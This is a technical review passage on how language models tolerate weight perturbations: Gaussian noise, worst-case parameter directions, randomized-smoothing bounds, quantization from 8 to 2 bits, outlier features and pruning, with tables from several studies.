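Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with 127 million parameters, one with an ordinary optimizer and one with fresh Gaussian noise added to the weights at every step, then measured the loss under increasing noise. If the approximation holds, doubling σ should quadruple the rise in loss. The table compares the measured rise with this prediction, scaled to match the measurement at σ = 0.010.

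| Noise σ | Ordinary training: measured rise | Predicted | Training with noise: measured rise | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.035 | 4.36 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.245 |

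The rule holds for the ordinary model up to about σ = 0.010 and then fails quickly. At σ = 0.035, the rise is more than four times the prediction, and perplexity is about 78 times its original value. Training with noise cut the average curvature to about a quarter and extended the range where the rule holds.

The failure occurs partly because errors multiply one another. Applying two noisy matrices in succession gives the correct result plus a term for each matrix's error and a term that contains both errors. That last term is negligible when each error is 2% of the signal but not when each is half of it, and a stack of layers has many such terms.

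The formula also explains why different random draws give nearly identical results. If K directions shared the curvature equally, the standard deviation of the rise across draws would be √(2/K) of its mean, or 0.14% for a million directions.

### Why a chosen direction is so much worse

Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of N weights and rises by ½h times the square of any change in that sum. Random errors of size σ change the sum by about σ√N, so the loss rises by about ½hσ²N. If the errors all have the same sign, the sum changes by σN and the loss rises by ½hσ²N², which is N times as much, even though the individual errors are no larger. The difference comes from the products of different errors in the squared sum, which average to zero when the errors are random but all raise the loss when the errors have the same sign.

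In a real model, the Hessian's eigenvalues play the role of h, and each is the curvature along one of N mutually perpendicular directions. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) measures flatness by the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the average, tr(H)/N. Random noise of total length R raises the loss by about ½R² times the average, while a change of the same length along the sharpest direction raises it by ½R² times λ_max.

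These two curvatures differ by many orders of magnitude. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the eigenvalues of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled version of Llama. On news text, the largest positive eigenvalue was about 23,700 and the average works out to about 0.0000017, a ratio of about ten billion. Only a few dozen of the 70 billion directions had large eigenvalues, positive or negative. The average is uncertain, because each estimate used one random starting vector and only ten steps of the algorithm, at the limit of 32-bit precision. On Wikipedia text the average was nearly ten thousand times higher, which still leaves a ratio above a million.

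Random noise does little damage because only a tiny part of it lies along any one direction. At σ = 0.003, noise on 70 billion weights has a total length of about 790, but its component along the sharpest direction is typically just 0.003, which would add only about 0.1 to the loss. *HERO* (2021) considers the worst case, the smallest change that raises the loss by a given amount, and finds that this change shrinks as the eigenvalues grow. If we ignore the gradient, raising the loss by c takes a step of length √(2c/λ_max). With Granziol's estimate of λ_max, a step of length 0.009 in the sharpest direction would raise the loss by 1.

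Granziol also found large negative eigenvalues, down to about −82,000. The loss curves steeply downward along the corresponding directions, so the model is not at a true minimum for that text. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of the model's own training data, but they persisted on other text. Random noise has as small a component along the downward-curving directions as along the harmful ones, which is why it rarely improves the loss.

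#### The worst-case experiment

Chen and colleagues showed this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They searched for the most damaging direction in which to change each model's parameters, using changes of the same total length as random noise. They then scored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety as they moved the parameters along that direction. Every score was already at its worst at the smallest step they plotted, so the four curves overlapped.

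The experiment shows that a destructive direction exists but not how short a destructive step can be. The random-direction test on Qwen2.5-7B used steps 0.0005 apart, or a length of about 42. If the worst-case plots used the same spacing, their first step was thousands of times longer than the destructive step of 0.009 that Granziol's curvature suggests for a larger model.

Retraining changes a model's parameters in directions that are neither random nor the worst possible. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless retraining should do no more damage than random noise of the same size, because it is meant to improve the model. This did not always hold in their own small-model experiments. Random noise with a total length of about 56 raised the ordinary GPT-2-style model's loss on its original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.07. Retraining on C4, a collection of web pages, raised that loss to 3.51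 with a change of only about 0.56 in length.

Moving a model's parameters in certain directions can also damage one ability while largely sparing others. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's parameters in the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful requests, its safety collapsed quickly, while its general, mathematical and programming scores held up. Moving them in the direction produced by training on insecure code narrowed the safety basin, but the general-knowledge basin was as wide as it was in the secure-code direction.

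Random noise is just as unlikely to land in a small region of weights that would improve the model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured the width of the region of suitable nearby weights for nine behaviours, then tried 300 random changes at several noise levels for each model and behaviour. Behaviours with wider regions yielded more successful copies of the models, and the three with the narrowest regions yielded none in any model. On GSM8K, the same search found improved copies of 12 of the 18 models.

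#### How the layers interact

Granziol and Juarev tested whether layers can be treated separately by comparing how a random change across the model affects each layer's slopes with how only the part of the change inside that layer affects them. The difference was 94% of the full effect in Qwen-0.6B and 121% in a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek programming model retrained on code, so most of the effect came from changes in other layers.

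With independent noise, these interactions between layers average out, so the expected total damage is the sum of the expected damage from each layer, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. A deliberately chosen change can exploit these interactions by altering several layers so that each alteration worsens the errors from the others. Bit flips chosen by an attacker likewise do far more harm than the same number of random flips.

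### A guarantee that covers every direction

Tolerance to random noise does give some protection against chosen changes, through a method called randomized smoothing. Let S(θ) be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and let G(θ) be its average over many copies of the model with Gaussian noise of size σ. Chen and colleagues apply a known theorem to the weights. For any new weights θ′,

G(θ′) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ )

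where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noisy copies of θ and θ′ form two clouds, each with a spread of σ along the line that joins their centres. If the centres are much closer together than σ, the two clouds contain nearly the same models, and no score can differ much between them on average.

Suppose σ = 0.003 and the noisy copies score 90%. They are then guaranteed to score at least 83% after any parameter change of length 0.001, at least 61% after any change of length 0.003, and at least 2% after any change of length 0.01. Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the guaranteed radius for Qwen2.5-7B, but the noisy copies would have to score about 99.96% to guarantee even 50% at that distance.

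The bound holds for every kind of change, including one in the worst-case direction. However, it applies only to the average score of the noisy copies, not to the original model, so the user would have to add fresh noise after the change. The guaranteed distances are also tiny compared with the changes that happen in practice.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Total length |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed radius at σ = 0.003 | 0.01 |
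| Retraining on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Retraining on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| The developer's long-context version | 152 |
| Random noise at σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized relative | 1,821 |

The guaranteed radius is only about 3σ, while the random noise the model tolerates has a total length of σ√N. Since √N is about 84,000 for this model, the radius is about 25,000 times shorter than the noise. Widening the basin lengthens the guaranteed radius in proportion.

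### Does training make models flatter?

Chen and colleagues found that the basin widens gradually during pre-training. They attribute this to the randomness of training on small batches of data, which theory suggests steers weights toward flat regions. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found what looks like the opposite in OLMo-2 7B. They measured how far the weights can move along the next training update before the loss rises. That distance increased early on, then shrank through the rest of pre-training and the stage after it, so the loss landscape became sharper.

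The two results are compatible because the average curvature over random directions can fall while the curvature along the training update rises. Kalra and colleagues link the rise to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Large updates are unstable where the loss curves sharply, so the weights can settle in sharper regions as developers lower the learning rate late in training.

Flatness also depends on the scale of the weights. If we multiply the token table and every matrix that writes into the hidden state by ten, RMSNorm removes the factor and the model's predictions don't change. But the curvature for those weights falls a hundredfold, because the same σ is ten times smaller relative to them. Raw traces, like raw values of σ, therefore can't be safely compared between model families. *Momentum Streams* reduces this problem by scaling its random direction to the size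 of each weight matrix.

### Damage that does not cancel

An error in a single weight doesn't cancel, because there are no other errors to offset it. If weight wⱼ changes by Δ, the output changes by Δxⱼ, however wide the layer is. Normalization can then spread the damage to other entries. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries of size 1, so its length is 64, and a corrupted weight turns one entry into 640. The length rises to about 643, and RMSNorm shrinks all the other entries to about a tenth of their correct size.

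In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and scored each parameter by its immediate influence on the model's output. They found that a small subset of parameters accounted for a disproportionate share of the fragility.

Large activations weaken the cancellation even when noise covers every weight. If one activation accounts for nearly all the length of x, the error is roughly that activation multiplied by a single random draw, and the other 4,095 inputs contribute too little to cancel it. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about |wⱼ|/σ, where wⱼ is the weight that multiplies the large activation.

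Errors don't average out over a long text, because the noise in the weights is the same for every token. Two tokens with similar activations receive similar errors, so a noisy model has a persistent bias toward some outputs. Consistent with this, Dufour and colleagues found that mild weight noise acts much like a fixed random change to the final scores. Once such a bias changes a token, the model continues from different text, and cancellation inside its layers can't restore the original.

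## How much rounding can a model absorb?

Rounding is the most common way that a model's weights change after training. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the originals. Researchers have scored many such copies on the same tests as the originals, and these comparisons amount to a large natural experiment on how slightly damaging every weight affects a model.

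### The size of a rounding error

A format with b bits has 2ᵇ allowed values. If a quantizer spaces them evenly from the smallest weight, L, to the largest, U, the gap between neighbours, called the step, is

Δ = (U − L) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Suppose the weights run from −0.06 to 0.06 and b, the number of bits per weight, is 4. The 16 allowed values are 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.0137 rounds to 0.012, an error of 0.0017.

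When the steps are fine compared with the spread of the weights, every error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 is about equally likely. Averaging e² over that interval gives a mean squared error of Δ²/12. To turn this into relative error energy, suppose the weights have standard deviation s and the allowed values reach three standard deviations either side of zero. The step is then 6s/(2ᵇ − 1), so

E = Δ² / (12s²) = 3 / (2ᵇ − 1)²

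The energy of the rounding error is 0.005% at 8 bits, 1.3% at 4 bits, 6% at 3 bits and 33% at 2 bits. Each bit removed multiplies it by at least four.

The 4-bit figure is close to the 0.9% that Chen, Beyer and colleagues measured in Qwen3-32B. Real quantizers produce slightly less error than the formula predicts because they usually give each group of 64 or 128 weights its own step size. A group of 128 normally distributed weights spans about 5.2 standard deviations on average, rather than 6, which lowers the 4-bit figure to about 1.0%.

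Rounding error also depends on where the allowed values are placed. Some formats centre them on zero, which wastes part of the range when the weights are off-centre. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) gives the example of weights between −0.8 and 1.2. A grid centred on zero has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, so its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid fitted to the weights, and its squared error is 1.44 times as large.

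### Accuracy at each bit width

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of ten open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on commonsense, knowledge and reasoning. They report retention, the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains after rounding. The table compares their results for the Qwen3 family with the formula. They rounded these models with GPTQ, which limits the effect of rounding errors better than plain rounding does.

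| Bits | E from the formula | Gaussian σ with the same E, if s = 0.02 | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.005% | 0.00014 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.0023 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.0049 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.012 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The collapse occurs roughly where expected from the noise experiments, in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had lost their programming ability by σ = 0.006. That value falls between the 3-bit and 2-bit rows. The comparison assumes s = 0.02, so it checks only the order of magnitude.

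Size helps a great deal at 4 and 3 bits and not at all at 2. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the advantage to how errors pass from layer to layer, using the approximation

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ GₗRₗ + Qₗ

Rₗ is the error energy in the hidden state entering layer l, relative to the energy of the correct hidden state. Qₗ is the new error that rounding the layer's weights introduces, and Gₗ is the factor by which the layer scales the error it receives. At 3 bits, Gₗ stayed above 1 through the middle layers of the smaller models, while the larger models mostly left errors unchanged or shrank them slightly. The larger models also introduced less new error at most layers. Weaker amplification helps explain why large models tolerate more noise than their width alone would predict.

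Other measurements at 8 and 4 bits agree with the upper half of the table. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found an 8-bit floating-point format essentially lossless, even when activations were rounded too. 8-bit integer formats lowered accuracy by 1% to 3% per task, and 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations did about as well. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), most 8-bit copies stayed within 2.5% of the original's accuracy, while 4-bit results varied with the method and the task.

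There are exceptions. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions about patient records. The model's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits but to 65.1% at 8 bits. A weight error of 0.005% is too small to plausibly explain the 8-bit drop, so the cause is probably another part of that 8-bit scheme, such as its handling of activations.

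Preserving a model's benchmark scores takes fewer bits than preserving its behaviour. Helcig and colleagues gave each layer its own precision, from 2 to 8 bits, and looked for the lowest average that met a target. Benchmark accuracy stayed within its normal run-to-run variation at averages as low as 3.3 bits, depending on the model. A stricter target, 99% overlap between the next-token probabilities of the original and rounded models, took 5 to 6 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, grids centred on zero needed 7.0 bits to reach that overlap, while off-centre grids needed 5.5.

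### The change between 4 bits and 2 bits

Rounding resembles random noise only while the steps between allowed values are small. *Model compression via distillation and quantization* (2018) proves a result for randomized rounding, which moves each weight up or down by chance so that the rounded value is correct on average. The error in a layer's output then has a mean of zero and approaches a bell curve as the layer gets wider. Ordinary rounding has no such guarantee, because the weight itself determines the error.

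*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the resemblance breaks down, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and questions about facts such as a person's citizenship. At 4 bits, the correct answer usually stayed among the model's top few candidates even when it was no longer first. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands, and the model produced common filler words instead.

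They then compared the 50 main directions of the error in the hidden state with the 50 main directions of the correct signal, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits. Two unrelated sets of 50 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.012, so their description of the 4-bit error as resembling random noise is loose. Some of the extra overlap may arise because later layers process the error together with the signal.

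Rounding to 2 bits also changed the sign of more than 30% of the gate values in the feed-forward blocks. Because SiLU suppresses negative gate values, a sign change can switch an internal entry on or off. Such damage does not fade in later layers. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits and leaving the other 30 intact reduced accuracy to 42% on facts that both the original model and its 4-bit copy had answered correctly.

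The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily they can be repaired. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits and amplifying the output of the model's most confident layer recovered 75% of the facts that Llama-3.1-8B lost at 4 bits. Nothing the researchers tried without retraining worked on the 2-bit model.

### Outlier features

Even 8-bit rounding once seemed to fail on large models. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) rounded both the weights and the activations of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. A standard 8-bit method raised the perplexity of the 2.7-billion-parameter model only from 14.43 to 15.11, but it raised that of the 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, leaving the largest model worse than the rounded 6.7-billion-parameter one.

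The cause was outlier features, positions in the hidden state whose activations are unusually large for many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues counted a position as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of tokens. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers from 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six positions of the hidden state. The jump at this size depended partly on which models they compared; outliers grew smoothly as models predicted text better, as measured by perplexity.

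A few large values make rounding much less accurate for all the others because the largest value sets the step size. Suppose the ordinary entries of a hidden state have a standard deviation of 1 and the largest is 4. An 8-bit grid with 127 steps on each side of zero has a step of 4/127, or about 0.03, and the mean squared rounding error is 0.008% of the ordinary entries' variance. If one entry is 60, the step grows to 0.47 and the error to 1.9%, about 225 times as much. With 4 bits and seven steps on each side, the step would be 8.6, and nearly every ordinary entry would round to zero.

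Giving each token its own rounding step does not help, since nearly every token has outliers in the same few positions. Setting the outliers to zero does not help either. It raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random positions raised it by about 0.1%.

The fix splits each matrix multiplication in two. It multiplies the positions that contain values above 6, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and everything else in 8 bits. With this change, the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45, and OPT models with up to 175 billion parameters kept their 16-bit accuracy.

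### How better methods place the error

Rounding only the weights leaves outlier activations exact, but the weights that multiply them still need careful rounding. Most leading methods use sample activations to shift the rounding error away from the directions those activations occupy.

Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022) introduced GPTQ and used it to round the weights of models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits with negligible loss of accuracy. GPTQ rounds weights one at a time, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for each error. If two inputs are always equal, for example, changing the second weight by −0.01 cancels an error of +0.01 in the first. The weights end up further from their original values, but the output barely changes.

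Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large activations and divides those activations by the same factor. This keeps their product the same but shrinks the rounding error on those weights by that factor. SPQR stores a small share of sensitive weights at higher precision, which also protects the rare "super weights" whose loss can make a model unusable.

Rotation deals with outliers by spreading them out. An orthogonal matrix R changes the coordinates of a vector without changing its length, and because RᵀR is the identity,

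Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

The program can therefore round WRᵀ and Rx instead of W and x. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a suitable R turns one value of 60 into a contribution of 60/64, or about 0.94, to every entry, so no single value dominates the rounding step any more. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that the ratio of the largest activation to the typical one was 7 to 47 without rotation and 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation. Standard software could rotate one of Qwen3-4B's inputs only in separate blocks, and this incomplete rotation left outliers behind. Rounding that single input to 4 bits raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3.

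Zhou and colleagues' retention figures show how much the placement of the error matters. They are averages over eleven benchmarks, so they differ slightly from the figures for the Qwen3 family above.

| Model | Plain rounding, 4 bits | Plain rounding, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | SPQR, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.6% | 39.3% | 73.4% | 67.5% | 88.5% |
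| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 40.0% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 37.9% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 64.0% | 87.1% | 90.8% | 94.5% |

At 4 bits the rounding method hardly matters, and plain rounding sometimes beats AWQ. But at 3 bits, Qwen3-8B keeps 38% of its ability with plain rounding and 91% with SPQR.

To see where the gains came from, the researchers split the signal-to-noise ratio of each matrix's output into three terms, measured in decibels:

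SNR = M + S − N

M, which equals −10 log₁₀ E, measures the size of the weights relative to their error. S measures how strongly the activations line up with the weights, and N how strongly they line up with the error. Removing bits lowered M and changed little else. SPQR had a high M and a low N, while plain rounding had a low M and a high N. GPTQ had a low M, as expected, since it accepts larger weight errors in exchange for better-placed ones. AWQ's advantage came from smaller errors, but those errors lined up more with the activations, which offset part of the gain.

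### How far rounding is evidence about random damage

The results for plain rounding are good evidence that models of 7 billion parameters or more can absorb an evenly spread error of about 1% of the weights' energy. The best 3-bit and 2-bit results are much weaker evidence about random damage, because SPQR and GPTQ control where the error goes.

Even plain rounding is gentler than some kinds of random noise. No weight moves by more than half a step, and the step is scaled to each group of weights, so matrices with small weights receive small errors. The largest weights get no more error than the rest, whereas on analog chips the noise grows in proportion to the weight. This may be why Llama-3-8B kept 92% of its above-chance accuracy under plain 4-bit rounding, with an E near 1.3%, but lost about a third of its GSM8K score on analog chips, with an E of 2.25%. The comparison is rough because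 the tests also differ.

Studies comparing rounding error with noise of the same size give mixed results. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) found that rounding and artificial noise of the same total size had similar effects in some model families but not in others. In two chat models with 3 billion parameters, Kaya found that the real 4-bit error shifted behaviour in a consistent direction and roughly in proportion to its size, while the shifts from shuffled and Gaussian errors of equal size averaged out near zero.

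How much rounding a model's activations can tolerate depends on outliers. Without rotation, rounding sets most small values to zero and so deletes part of the signal. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that this harmed a model's ability to look things up in its prompt far more than Gaussian noise of the same size did. After a full rotation, the rounding error acted much more like noise. However, on Llama-3.2-3B with rotation, matched Gaussian noise produced the same perplexity as rounding but reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, 3.1 times as much.

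Rounding can also change how a model responds to further noise. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added Gaussian noise with σ from 0.0001 to 0.01 to code-writing models before and after quantization. The quantized copies were generally more robust, including those of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's model was about equally robust in both forms.

### Tasks that lose most

Rounding harms performance on commonsense questions less than it harms factual knowledge and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B at 3 bits, retention was 89.5% on commonsense tests, 77.4% on factual knowledge and 76.5% on reasoning. In Qwen3-0.6B the figures were 55.3%, 15.5% and 20.9%. Some of this gap may come from the test format, since the commonsense tests were all multiple-choice, while the other two groups included written answers.

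Rare facts are especially vulnerable to rounding. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits, using the settings that gave the best perplexity. Perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions without reference material fell by 10% to 23%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three knew as one that all of them knew. Noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact, so this pattern probably holds for random damage in general.

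Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and rounding can make that chain longer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that 3-bit and 4-bit copies often still reach the right answer, but with more steps and more repetition. The extra text cancels part of the speed gained by rounding.

Accuracy drops as precision falls further. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 4-bit weights largely preserved accuracy, but 3-bit GPTQ made the chains of thought 32% longer on one benchmark. The 14-billion-parameter version lost only 4.0% of its accuracy under 3-bit AWQ. The quantized models that lost the most accuracy also wrote the longest chains, and the paper hypothesizes that the extra reasoning causes some of the errors.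 The reverse is also possible, since a model that makes mistakes may take longer to finish.

In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), 2-bit copies of the models fell into loops, ran out of tokens and often failed to finish reasoning. These problems were mild in Qwen3-32B and much worse in Qwen3-8B.

### More training data, less tolerance

Models that have learned from more data per parameter lose more when engineers round them. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. They then rounded each model and fitted the rise in loss with

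δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and C, a, b and γ are fitted constants. Because a and b came out similar, the damage depends mainly on the ratio D/N. The exponential in P is what the quadratic approximation of the loss would predict, since each extra bit cuts the error energy about fourfold.

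The formula implies that, past some point, training on more data increases the damage from rounding more than it reduces the loss, so the rounded model ends up worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model stores more information in each weight as it trains, so the same error does more harm. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) also found that rounding does more damage to smaller models and to those trained on more tokens.

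Zhou and colleagues' results fit this pattern in models of practical size. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Llama-3-8B on about 2,000. With plain 3-bit rounding, Llama-2 kept 60% of its ability and Llama-3 kept 39%. With GPTQ, they kept 82% and 68%. This is only supporting evidence, because the models also differ in other ways, including their vocabulary.

The finding seems to conflict with the basin experiments, in which tolerance to noise grew during pre-training. The results may differ because they use different scales for noise. The basin's width is an absolute σ, while a rounding step grows with the weights. If the weights grow during training, a model could tolerate a larger σ and still lose more from a rounding error of the same relative size. The experiments also use different measures of damage, and a benchmark score can hold steady while the loss rises.

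### Training with rounded weights

Low-precision training is a separate matter from tolerance, because the training process can search for weights that work well on a coarse grid. A good model trained at 4 bits is therefore no evidence that an ordinary model could survive 4-bit rounding. Kumar and colleagues describe the cost of low-precision training as a loss of effective parameters:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ_w))

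where P is the training precision of the weights and γ_w a fitted constant. When the activations and attention are rounded as well, they estimate that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of a fixed training budget. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

Models trained at low precision lose less when engineers round them further, much as training with Gaussian noise widens the basin.

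Retraining can also recover abilities lost to rounding. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), plain rounding to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits left Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters scoring zero on five tests of written mathematics and programming. Training the rounded models to imitate the originals on prepared text, where a model never has to continue from its own mistakes, restored short answers well but long derivations poorly.

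*Right On Q* (2026) trained low-bit Qwen3 models on text that the models had generated themselves. Its method had the best average score at every size and precision tested, with the largest gains on long reasoning problems. At 2 bits, its 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter models from every competing method.

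## How much of a model can be deleted?

Engineers delete weights to save memory and computation, so nearly all the published evidence concerns weights chosen for deletion because they seemed unimportant. That evidence is a poor guide to accidental loss, because which weights are lost matters more than how many.

### Random deletion and chosen deletion

Suppose an accident deletes each weight in a row independently with probability p. Over many such accidents, the output w·x has

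mean = (1 − p) w·x

variance = p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Deleting a random fraction p of the weights adds noise with random signs, which mostly cancels in a wide layer, as Gaussian noise does. It also shrinks the weights by a uniform factor on average, and this effect doesn't cancel. The expected squared error, relative to the squared weights, is p, of which noise accounts for p(1 − p) and shrinkage for p². Shrinkage is therefore a tenth of the squared error at p = 10% and half at p = 50%. Normalization removes shrinkage of the whole hidden state, but not of one block's output relative to the others. Shrinking the queries and keys also makes the attention scores more alike, so each token spreads its attention more evenly.

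Choosing which weights to delete avoids most of this error. By Sharma and Dobek's formula, deleting a weight w that multiplies activations of typical size r adds about r²w² to the squared error of the output, so deleting the weights with the smallest |w|·r adds the least error. Magnitude pruning ignores r and deletes the weights with the smallest |w|. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which ranks weights by |w|·r. Deleting half of LLaMA-7B's weights raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, but only to 7.26 with Wanda.

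The table shows the error energy for random deletion and for deleting the smallest weights first, assuming the weights follow a bell curve. The last three columns are perplexities from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) for OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with a perplexity of 27.6 when undamaged. ETAPS was the best method in that comparison.

| Share deleted | E, random | E, smallest first | Perplexity, magnitude pruning | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, ETAPS |
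|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7% | 200 | 39 | 31 |
| 60% | 60% | 13% | 938 | 76 | 35 |
| 70% | 70% | 22% | 3,855 | 344 | 43 |
| 80% | 80% | 35% | 4,882 | 1,873 | 59 |
| 90% | 90% | 56% | 6,513 | 4,333 | 80 |

Direct tests of random deletion are scarce. The closest comparison between random and selective deletion concerns the gate-projection matrices, which hold a little under 30% of each layer's weights in models of the Llama and Qwen type. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, deleted a random 25% of these weights in several layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at once. The model then got stuck repeating itself in 41% of its responses, compared with 2% when they damaged the key matrices instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used Wanda to choose half of the gate-projection weights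 for deletion, and Qwen-7B's average score on six mathematics tests fell only from 40.2% to 39.4%. The experiments measured different things, but solving mathematics problems demands more of a model than avoiding repetition, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of choosing which weights to delete.

Smaller models tolerated the same deletion less well. Qwen-3B's score fell from 37.7% to 21.1% and Qwen-0.5B's from 10.4% to 1.9%. When the researchers deleted only an eighth of the gate-projection weights, all three models scored within about two and a half points of their original level.

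The noise experiments are only a rough guide to the effects of random deletion across a whole model. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, deleting 9% of them at random produces the same mean squared error in the weights as the noise that eliminated programming ability in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### The 2023 estimate of 30% to 50%

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, proposed that each model has an "essential sparsity" for a given task. This is the share of its weights that engineers can delete, smallest first, before performance drops by more than 1% and then declines much faster. They estimated this share at roughly 30% to 50% in BERT, an early language model from Google, and in OPT models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. OPT-1.3B could lose about 40% of its weights, or more than 500 million.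 The share depended more on the task than on the model's size. BERT-base has roughly a tenth as many parameters as OPT-1.3B, but it could lose about 60% of them on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

After choosing and deleting weights in one step, the researchers trained the remaining weights of most of these models on each task, which gave the models a chance to compensate. They tested only Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, without further training, and found a similar pattern in its MMLU scores.

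The estimate roughly agrees with the evidence on rounding. If weights follow a bell curve, the smallest 30% hold about 1.5% of the energy, close to the error of 4-bit rounding, which does little harm to larger models. The smallest 50% hold about 7%, close to the error of plain 3-bit rounding, which does a great deal of harm.

The study also found that BERT tolerated deletion better when it had trained on more distinct text. Every copy trained for the same 50,000 steps, so this result may not contradict the finding that more training data makes rounding more harmful.

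*SparseGPT* (2023) found that magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, could remove only about 10% of OPT-175B's weights and up to 30% of BLOOM-176B's before accuracy dropped significantly. The paper's own method, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, could remove 60% of OPT-175B's weights with a similar rise in perplexity.

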